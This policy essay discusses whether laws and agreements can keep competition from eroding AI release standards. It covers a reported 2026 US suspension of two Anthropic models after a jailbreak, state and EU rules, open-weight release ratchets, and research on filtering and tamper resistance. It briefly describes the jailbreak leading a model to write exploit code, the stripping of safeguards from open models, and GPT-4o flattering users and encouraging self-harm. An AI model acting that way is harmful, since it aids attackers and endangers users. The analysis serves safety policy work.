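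## Can governments set a release bar that competition does not erode?

A government can make every company that sells models in its territory meet the same standard, while the members of a voluntary pact can't force an outside company to join. Whether a government does this depends on who chooses the standard.

A legal minimum limits how far competition can lower a developer's release standard. Suppose a developer's policy requires a model to refuse 95% of forbidden hacking requests before release, and a rival starts selling one that refuses 80%. A law that requires each company to publish a policy and follow it prevents secret breaches, but the developer can still change its figure to 80%, publish the new version and release lawfully. If the law itself sets a minimum of 90%, the developer can drop only to 90%, and the rival has to improve its model or leave the market.

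Most current laws require developers to publish their own safety policies and follow them. In June 2026, however, the US government intervened directly in the release of individual models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, a US government directive barred all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

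The government has never published the directive, so its legal basis has to be inferred. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but they usually concern particular customers, and a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

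The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also sells its own models, reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could also write the code.

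This was an argument from marginal risk, and a fairly good one if Anthropic's tests were right, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same things with GPT-5.5. But if a government always accepted this argument, its bar would fall whenever any company released a model with weaker safeguards. The government's side of the dispute is also hard to judge, because nearly all of the technical detail comes from Anthropic.

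Anthropic got its models back into use partly by strengthening their safeguards. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, after almost 19 days.

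### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) reported 20 initial partners and quoted Sam Altman's memo to staff, which described approval as "customer by customer".

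No published order backs the request. A White House official later told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release. OpenAI still had good reason to agree, because its main rival, Anthropic, had just lost two models in one evening. But fear of a similar order can't be the whole explanation, because Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before the order against Anthropic. Altman also told his staff that a limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release quickly, according to The Information.

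The government's bar was stricter than OpenAI's own. The strongest version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers it found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials therefore used a competitor's model as the reference point for tightening a release, whereas a company can cite a competitor to relax its safeguards.

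After further tests by CAISI, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited launch.

### What rivals gained

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many customers left Anthropic during the suspension, but OpenAI probably gained little. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and those that needed a strong model could stay with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. OpenAI released its own new model to approved partners in the last days of the suspension, and to the public eight days after Fable 5 came back.

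Chinese developers faced neither restriction. Their downloadable models may also have become more attractive to foreign customers of American companies, who had all learned that Washington could end their access without notice. Customers don't run that risk with a model they have downloaded. Sales in June wouldn't show this gain. I infer it from the customers' interests, and confirming it would require data on what they bought afterwards.

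The order could have damaged competition much more if the government had left OpenAI alone. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, even though Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws. Just Security wrote that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a link to the Department of War's February decision to label the company a supply chain risk. A bar that applies to only one company penalizes it for drawing the government's attention, and gives its rivals no reason to be more careful unless they expect the same treatment.

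Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this power to be set out in law and to be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. After its models became available again, it called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

### A federal review with secret terms

President Trump had ordered officials to design a review process on 2 June, ten days before the directive. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, has three main steps:

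1. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model", using classified tests and a classified threshold.
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Taking part is voluntary, and this section of the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. But the order leaves intact the powers that agencies already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls and has done so.

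Officials finished the details of the voluntary AI safety tests in early August, but a White House official wouldn't immediately say how the government would measure or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The administration then told companies at a meeting that it wouldn't publish the framework, and it still hadn't by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

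People briefed on the meetings disclosed some of the terms. Axios reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they would release. Testing these versions gives a better picture of what the public will use, but leaves companies less time to fix any problems found.

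The reference to state-of-the-art capabilities could weaken the bar over time. Suppose the government reviews a model that scores 100 on its hacking tests because that is the best score so far. A year later the best score is 150, and another company submits a model that scores 100. If "state of the art" means close to the current best, the government would not review the second model, although it is just as good at hacking. That might be reasonable if defenders have repaired the flaws such a model can find, but nobody would have checked whether they had. A fixed score would avoid this problem, and the classified threshold may contain one.

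Secrecy also makes it harder for the framework to act as a common standard, because a developer that hasn't seen the test can't be confident that its competitors face the same one. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) found that others might not take part because they knew too little about it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition of groups from the left and right that wanted the text published.

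The testers' independence is also in doubt. CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead might be tempted to rush a favourable result, although the report does not show that it has.

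The White House accord of 29 September added separate voluntary promises on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), and its text left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor could expose a company that ignores its own controls. But unless the January standards include a minimum level of safety, the accord won't stop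 a company from choosing weaker controls.

### Could a developer lawfully follow a rival down?

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, allows competition to erode the release bar, because a large frontier developer may change the thresholds in its own framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could meet that duty by saying that a competitor has already released a similar model, if that were true. A company might not even need to change its framework. For example, if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards under section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, it would arguably still be following its policy.

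The law does make it risky for a developer to lower its bar quietly. By the time it releases a new model, the developer has to publish a transparency report that includes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, and it may not make materially false statements about that risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with sales of $10 billion a year, the maximum fine equals about 53 minutes of revenue, so the fine matters less than the bad publicity.

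The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, prohibiting large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it to follow California's approach, and the amended version dropped the prohibition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar prohibition, SB 1047, in 2024.

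A ban on unreasonable risk would have been vague, but it might have resisted competition fairly well. American courts have long refused to treat a practice as reasonable just because it is common in an industry. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided with working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer today, but only in a lawsuit after the harm had happened.

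Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits should make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it follows a threshold, but they wouldn't prevent the company from lowering the threshold first.

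The European Union comes closest to setting its own bar. Its AI Act requires developers of highly capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to things such as public health or security. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to releasing a model only if they judge these risks acceptable. They write their own criteria for what is acceptable, so they have some room to loosen them to match a rival. But they have to justify the criteria to the European Commission, and because the legal duty concerns the risks of their own model, pointing to a competitor's carelessness is a poor defence.

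| Rules | Who chooses the threshold? | May a developer lower it because a rival did? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The developer | Apparently yes, on similar terms |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer, with outside audits from 2028 | Apparently yes, but an auditor may examine whether it follows the new one |
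| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, subject to the Commission's review | Only if it can still show that its own model's risks are acceptable |

The Commission can also do more than the American states if it disagrees. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in sales, 3% is $300 million, or about 11 days of revenue. That is enough to outweigh the benefit of many early launches, if the company thinks a fine is likely. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, and it doesn't appear to have ordered a withdrawal yet.

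### Level rules at home and rivals abroad

In the simple release game between two developers, a law that makes both wait gives each 3 units instead of 2 and removes the reason to release early. Anthropic's position offers some support for this, since it would accept a much longer wait before using new models in its own research if a law required everyone to wait.

The objection is that the law doesn't apply to every developer. If an American developer has to wait and a Chinese one doesn't, the American developer gets a payoff of 1 and the Chinese developer gets 4. Governments may then reason as the companies did, each keeping its rules weak because it expects the other to do the same.

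There is good evidence that such worries, along with lobbying, affect the rules governments write. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that the draft of Trump's June order would have given officials up to 90 days with a model before its release. After technology companies objected, the final version allowed 30. The order's stated aims include America's lead in AI and the rapid deployment of its best technology.

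The objection is weaker against a short review. If the United States is six months ahead in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, the low end of Dario Amodei's estimate in May, a 30-day delay in release uses up about a sixth of the lead and a 90-day delay about half. These losses don't add up from one model to the next if developers can keep working during the review. The federal framework may prevent that, because it limits employees' access to the model. If a company's staff rely on its newest model for research, a month without it also slows development of the next one.

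A government can also apply its bar to foreign companies. The EU's rules cover any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so a Chinese company can't gain an advantage over a European one there by taking less care. The rules don't help a European company competing with a Chinese one in Brazil or Indonesia, and downloadable models are hard to keep out of any country. But a large market gives foreign developers a strong reason to comply, particularly if maintaining one version of a model is cheaper than maintaining two.

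The fear of losing the lead is a good reason to keep release reviews short and to let development continue, but it doesn't justify having no minimum standard. This concern is much more serious for rules that limit how fast companies may develop AI.

### What Washington and Beijing would have to verify

An agreement between the United States and China could apply the same release bar to both countries' developers. Each country could see the other's public launches, but inspectors would still need to confirm that the model on sale was the one that passed the tests.

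One method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors would test a model in a secure room and record the hash of its weights. After the launch, they would calculate the hash of the weights on the developer's servers and compare the two. A match would show that the weights were the same, but not that the filters around the model were still switched on, so inspectors would also have to test the filters through the public service. Developers update their models often, and each new version would have a new hash and need at least a brief check.

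Anyone can test an open-weight model without access to someone else's servers, by downloading the file, calculating its hash and running the tests. American and British government testers have already examined Kimi K3. But if a model fails a test after its weights are published, it is too late to withdraw it.

The two countries would also have to share enough about their tests for each to trust the other's results. The American threshold is classified, so China couldn't confirm that an American model had stayed below it. Neither government wants to reveal which attacks on its own systems it fears most. They might instead use tests built for the purpose, such as breaking into imitation company networks, which would measure hacking skill without exposing real weaknesses.

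The two countries would also have to define a release. By June 2026 about 200 organisations were using Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had never put it on general sale. If access for approved users didn't count as a release, either country could let hundreds of companies use a model that had failed the tests without breaking the agreement. If it did count, the agreement would cover models that armies and intelligence agencies use, which neither side is likely to open to inspectors. A bar limited to commercial and public releases would leave out the secret military models that worry Amodei most, but it could still keep dangerous tools from criminals who threaten both countries.

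Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have proposed a common release standard. Their officials held a first formal meeting about AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and in July officials from the two countries argued over distillation. The hotline could at least help the two governments agree on what counts as a serious incident, which they would need to do before deciding what a release bar should prevent.

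## What could stop decisions on open weights from ratcheting?

A government can order a developer to switch off a closed model it finds dangerous, as the American government did with Fable 5, but it can't do that once the weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

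One developer's decision to publish affects all the others. If nine companies keep a dangerous kind of model closed and a tenth publishes one, criminals can use the published model, and the nine have less reason to keep theirs closed.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Several people can each take an action that would affect everyone. They all want what is best for the public, and each judges independently whether the action would help. If it would do harm, one person who mistakenly thinks it would help is enough to cause that harm.

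Suppose N developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 65%. With twenty developers it is 88%. If one of the ten is careless and has a 50% chance of error instead, the total rises from 65% to 81%.

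The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently, but they use many of the same tests, so they will tend to be wrong about the same models. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance would stay at 10%. The true figure probably lies between 10% and 65%. But the formula also assumes that nobody profits from publishing, so it understates the risk from companies.

The curse isn't a ratchet by itself, because it doesn't require developers to react to one another. A ratchet starts when one company's release becomes another's reason to publish. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the start-up Thinking Machines, gives an example. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, and concluded that they probably wouldn't. That decision seems sound, since Inkling was not near the frontier.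 But it was a judgement of marginal risk, and the baseline for the next company now includes Inkling.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to avoid the curse. Developers could share their evidence before deciding. Each could consider that it may be the most optimistic of the group, and ask why nobody else has published. Or they could decide as a group, for instance by majority vote. With ten developers and a 10% chance of error each, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 1 in 7,000.

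*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse affects only decision-makers who don't allow for it. That is right in theory, but a company that expects to gain customers by publishing weights has a reason not to allow for it.

A more serious objection is that lone dissenters have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably would have disagreed. They admit that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies discouraged dissent so strongly that a little more of it was useful. The second answer fits open weights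 well, because publishing a strong model brings a company attention, staff and customers, and so takes no unusual courage.

### A shared limit on what developers publish

The most direct remedy is for developers to agree on a capability ceiling. They would not publish the weights of any model that can do certain things, such as break into well-defended systems without help. Outside testers would check each model before release, and developers could freely publish any model below the ceiling.

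The testers would have to assume that users will remove the model's safeguards. Thinking Machines did this with Inkling by training versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and then testing what they could do. It also gave four outside organisations early access. The modified versions gave no help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks beyond what other open models already gave.

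Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the government's reviews should cover open models too. It says companies should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights, which it treats as a separate business decision. Anthropic also wants mandatory tests for capable open models, but conceded that the tests would work only if they were global, which would require the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. It thought agreement might be possible on biological weapons, which threaten China too.

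Agreement between governments would help even if they sometimes made mistakes. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights if it wanted to. If the United States and China each decided for all their own developers, and each had a 10% chance of misjudging a model, the chance of a wrong release would be 19%, instead of 65% with ten companies. But the two governments would still face the same problem as the ten companies, as Bostrom and colleagues point out about national laws in general. A third country could also host a developer.

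The hardest question is what to do after a developer releases a model that exceeds the limit. If the limit rises to match the new model, every other developer benefits from the breach, and the limit ratchets upward with each new breach. If it stays where it was, careful developers have to hold back models that are no more dangerous than one anybody can download. A reasonable compromise would let them match the published model only in the ability it has already made available, and only after outside tests have confirmed that ability. For example, if the published model were unusually good at hacking, developers still couldn't publish one that was good at designing biological viruses.

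### A fixed delay and a head start for defenders

Developers could instead agree to publish a model's weights only after equally capable closed models have been on sale for a set time. This already happens informally. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that OpenAI approved its gpt-oss models partly because they were weaker than the best closed ones.

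The effect of a fixed delay depends on how it compares with the present lag, which Mozilla puts at about 4.4 months. A three-month delay would rarely hold open models back. A twelve-month delay would hold them back by another seven or eight months. If the length of tasks that closed models can handle kept doubling every 5.5 months, the best closed model with that delay in place would handle tasks about 4.5 times as long as the best open one, compared with 1.74 times now.

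Chinese developers would have little reason to accept a twelve-month delay, because they attract users by offering nearly the best models for free. A delay of about four months would be much easier to agree on. They would lose little by it on average, and it would still protect the public if an open developer suddenly caught up with the frontier.

However, a delay doesn't limit how dangerous open models can eventually become. If closed models become able to design biological weapons, the rule would allow open models to do so a few months later. People could also dispute when the delay should start. If it ran from a closed model's launch, a company could postpone its rivals' releases by using its own model internally for longer before launching it.

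A delay is useful mainly if somebody uses the time. Suppose a new model reveals many software flaws, and defenders with early access fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. After four months 66% of the flaws remain, and after twelve months 28% do. In biology, where new vaccines and treatments can take years, a delay of four or twelve months would achieve little.

Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages. Defenders would first use the model through a monitored interface, and some could train it further on the developer's computers to build their own protective tools. Vetted safety researchers would study the weights directly. The public would then get monitored access, so the developer could see how people tried to misuse the model before deciding whether to publish the weights.

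A developer can do all this without anyone else's agreement and can stop at any stage. But Thinking Machines hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next. Until it does, a company under pressure from a rival could pass through every stage quickly and still say it had followed the plan.

### Can training make published weights safer?

Developers might avoid the problem if they could publish a model that was useful for ordinary work but lacked dangerous knowledge. Users can cheaply undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, so researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They call a model tamper-resistant if putting the knowledge back takes a lot of data, computing or skill.

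In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The strongest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about biological threats but did as well as the others on general tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, while earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

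Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example by a search tool. A second technique helped with that, but no defence in the study resisted attackers who combined the two approaches.

Ten thousand steps also cost little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing. They also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, removing viral proteins from the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Yet restoring the lost ability took only $47 to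 $79 of computing, even for the largest model. These estimates assume that an attacker already has suitable data and knows how to use it, but many attackers will lack one or both.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) presents a newer method that gives better results by one measure. Glarou and Jaggi used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and, every 50 training steps, used some of the removed documents to train the model to predict medical text poorly. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

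| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed with suppression as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The growing ratio is encouraging, because the models that matter most are much larger. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's original training data. On medical questions, the method's advantage over finer-grained filtering also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

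Some researchers doubt that lacking information protects a model from tampering at all. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that how quickly a model relearns something depends on more than the information it contains at release.

A different approach puts dangerous knowledge in separate parts of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, and trained the model so that most of what it learned about each subject went into that subject's module. Removing a module left a model much like one trained on data with that subject filtered out. A single training run produced five versions for about a fifth of the cost of training them separately. A company could therefore publish the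 weights of a version without the modules and sell the complete model, with its most valuable abilities, only to approved customers.

The method worked on models of up to 5 billion parameters, but Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Roland and colleagues tested it against an attacker with only about half a million tokens of training material, and they expect a stronger attacker to recover some of the missing knowledge.

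None of this yet justifies publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best for whole fields of science and poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, where the two are intertwined. They also think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering laborious.

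Filtering may still survive competition better than most safeguards because a rival that skipped it would save almost nothing. In *Deep Ignorance*, it used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

### Conditions set by hosting companies

Many people use open models through hosting companies instead of downloading them. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, had open weights. Hosts can verify customers' identities, keep logs, add filters and close accounts, so they could restore some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

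A developer can also impose conditions on companies through its licence. According to Lambert, the licence for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold. But most such conditions protect the developer's income.

If one host turns a criminal away, the criminal can try another or run the model privately, but the strongest open models need very expensive hardware. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top on a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Strict hosts would therefore force many attackers to use weaker models, though not a government or a well-funded gang. This protection will also shrink as smaller models improve.

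| Mechanism | Who has to take part | What outsiders can check | What one defector does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | Every developer able to exceed it | The model's abilities, if they get access before release | Makes the forbidden ability permanently available |
| Fixed delay | Every open developer near the frontier | Launch dates, but less easily which models are equal | Ends the wait for models of that level |
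| Early access for defenders | One developer and the defenders it chooses | Who had access and for how long | Shortens the head start |
| Filtering and modules | Each developer separately | What the model knows, but not what it read unless the data is public | Gives attackers an unfiltered alternative |
| Conditions set by hosts | Most of the large hosts | The hosts' rules, and their logs if an auditor has access | Serves the customers that others refuse |

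One careless developer can undermine any of these measures, but does less damage to early access for defenders. When a developer breaks a ceiling or delay, the other members of the agreement have given something up for little benefit. Defenders who expected four months of early access but got only two still keep the repairs they made.

### Two bargains with the law

Most of these measures would have companies publish less or later. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a trade that would make them publish more. The leading American developers want an antitrust safe harbour so they can cooperate against security threats. According to Just Security, their lawyers often won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. Under the proposal, a developer that used the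 safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

The proposal needs no cooperation from China. Outsiders could easily see whether a company had kept to its schedule, and a company that broke the bargain would lose its legal protection. Businesses could also plan around American open models instead of waiting for occasional releases.

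The proposal is less convincing as a way to stop a ratchet towards unsafe openness. A schedule creates pressure to approve the next model on time, and competition from China would add to that pressure. The independent evaluation would have to use a fixed standard, or evaluators could pass each model because it was only slightly riskier than the last. Companies that wanted to keep all their weights closed might also decide that the safe harbour wasn't a good enough reason to release them.

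The European Union offers open developers a smaller benefit, with a clearer limit. Its AI Act excuses some general-purpose models from duties such as maintaining technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on the model. According to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), the main conditions are that the licence lets people use, change and share the model, and that the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The developer must still respect copyright and summarise its training data, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*.

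Many models that people call open would not qualify for the EU's open-source exemptions. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the developer can't charge for the model. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* adds that a licence fails if it allows only research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Llama's old limit of 700 million monthly users would have disqualified it, and the revenue limits for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would probably disqualify them too.

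The exemption also doesn't remove the safety duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers of such models must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe, whether or not they publish the weights. A model may count as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so with 20 trillion training tokens, a model with 50 billion parameters would need 6 × 10²⁴ calculations and stay below the threshold, while one with 100 billion would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed it.

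This threshold doesn't move when a rival publishes something, so it can't ratchet. But it measures a model's size better than its danger. The largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' study was below a thousandth of the threshold, and such a specialised model might not count as general-purpose. The Commission can also use other criteria to classify a model as a systemic risk, which will matter more as small models improve.

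### The case for open release

Many supporters of open weights accept that misuse is possible but argue that restrictions would do more harm, partly because outsiders need the weights to find out whether AI is safe. For example, according to Thinking Machines, researchers who examined open models directly found that a single internal feature could control refusal and that much of the safety training affected only the first few words of an answer. A company that kept all its weights secret could have missed those weaknesses or hidden them. The open letter that Microsoft published also argues that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

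Open models also serve people whom companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes two cases, neither of which required anyone's permission: a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones without a signal.

The strongest argument for open weights is that, without them, a few companies could control the best AI. Those companies could decide who uses it, what it will discuss and how much it costs, and a government could put pressure on all of them at once. Lambert asks how people could trust one group to govern the technology safely. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone else depends on the owners of the strongest models. Concentrated control may also be hard to reverse, so irreversibility is a reason for caution about closing models as well as opening them.

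The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* adds that text alone isn't enough to make a weapon. An attacker also needs practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and governments can control some of those. Foreign open models will stay available whatever American law requires.

These arguments support different amounts of openness. Vetted access could meet much of the need for outside scrutiny, if developers gave it to critics as well as friends. The cassava model is small enough to run on a phone, so a limit on the most capable models would probably not affect it. The argument from physical barriers is reasonable for biological weapons but weak for hacking, where an attacker may need only a computer. The argument about power is harder to answer, because any system of approved access lets somebody refuse. But it mainly requires that strong models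 become available to everyone within a reasonable time, which a delay of a few months would not prevent.

### When each closure justifies the next

Caution can also ratchet if regulators judge each model by the risk it adds. A new open model looks more dangerous when similar models have stayed closed than when several are already public, so each company that withholds a new capability makes the next company's release look worse. As fewer people study strong open models, there will also be less evidence about how to make them safe, which regulators could take as another reason to keep them closed.

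Closed developers gain from this. Axios reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one person can block something useful. If ten reviewers must all approve a harmless model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, they will block it 65% of the time. A majority would almost never vote to block it. An agreement on open weights should therefore not give every member a veto, though if most members are companies with closed models, they might still vote for their own interests.

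Closure has gone furthest at the frontier. The Manhattan Institute notes that leading American developers don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. But there is no general ratchet towards closure at present, since Meta, Mistral and Amazon all published weights in the autumn of 2026. Any ratchet towards closure is also weaker than the one towards openness, because a company can start publishing weights again whenever it likes, though researchers and start-ups that have lost access may not survive until it does.

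Several rules could protect low-risk models. Anthropic supports exempting less capable models from mandatory tests, including those from start-ups and universities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers, so that stricter conditions for the most dangerous models need not apply to the rest. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* also favours tiers, and suggests that in future developers might give some weights only to verified users. The boundaries between tiers should depend on what a model can do. If they depended on its distance from the best closed model, a harmless model could fall under strict rules just because progress at the frontier had slowed.

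Restrictions could also expire unless the regulator or the developer renewed them with new evidence that the model was still dangerous. A model that was too dangerous to publish one year might be safe enough the next, after defenders had fixed the flaws it could exploit.

*Position* (2025) proposes to remedy the loss of outside research by requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" models. These would give outsiders something to study while adding much less risk than releasing the large models would. Because every frontier developer would have to release one, none would fall behind its rivals by doing so. However, a small model can't reveal everything about a large one, and some dangerous abilities may appear only in larger models.
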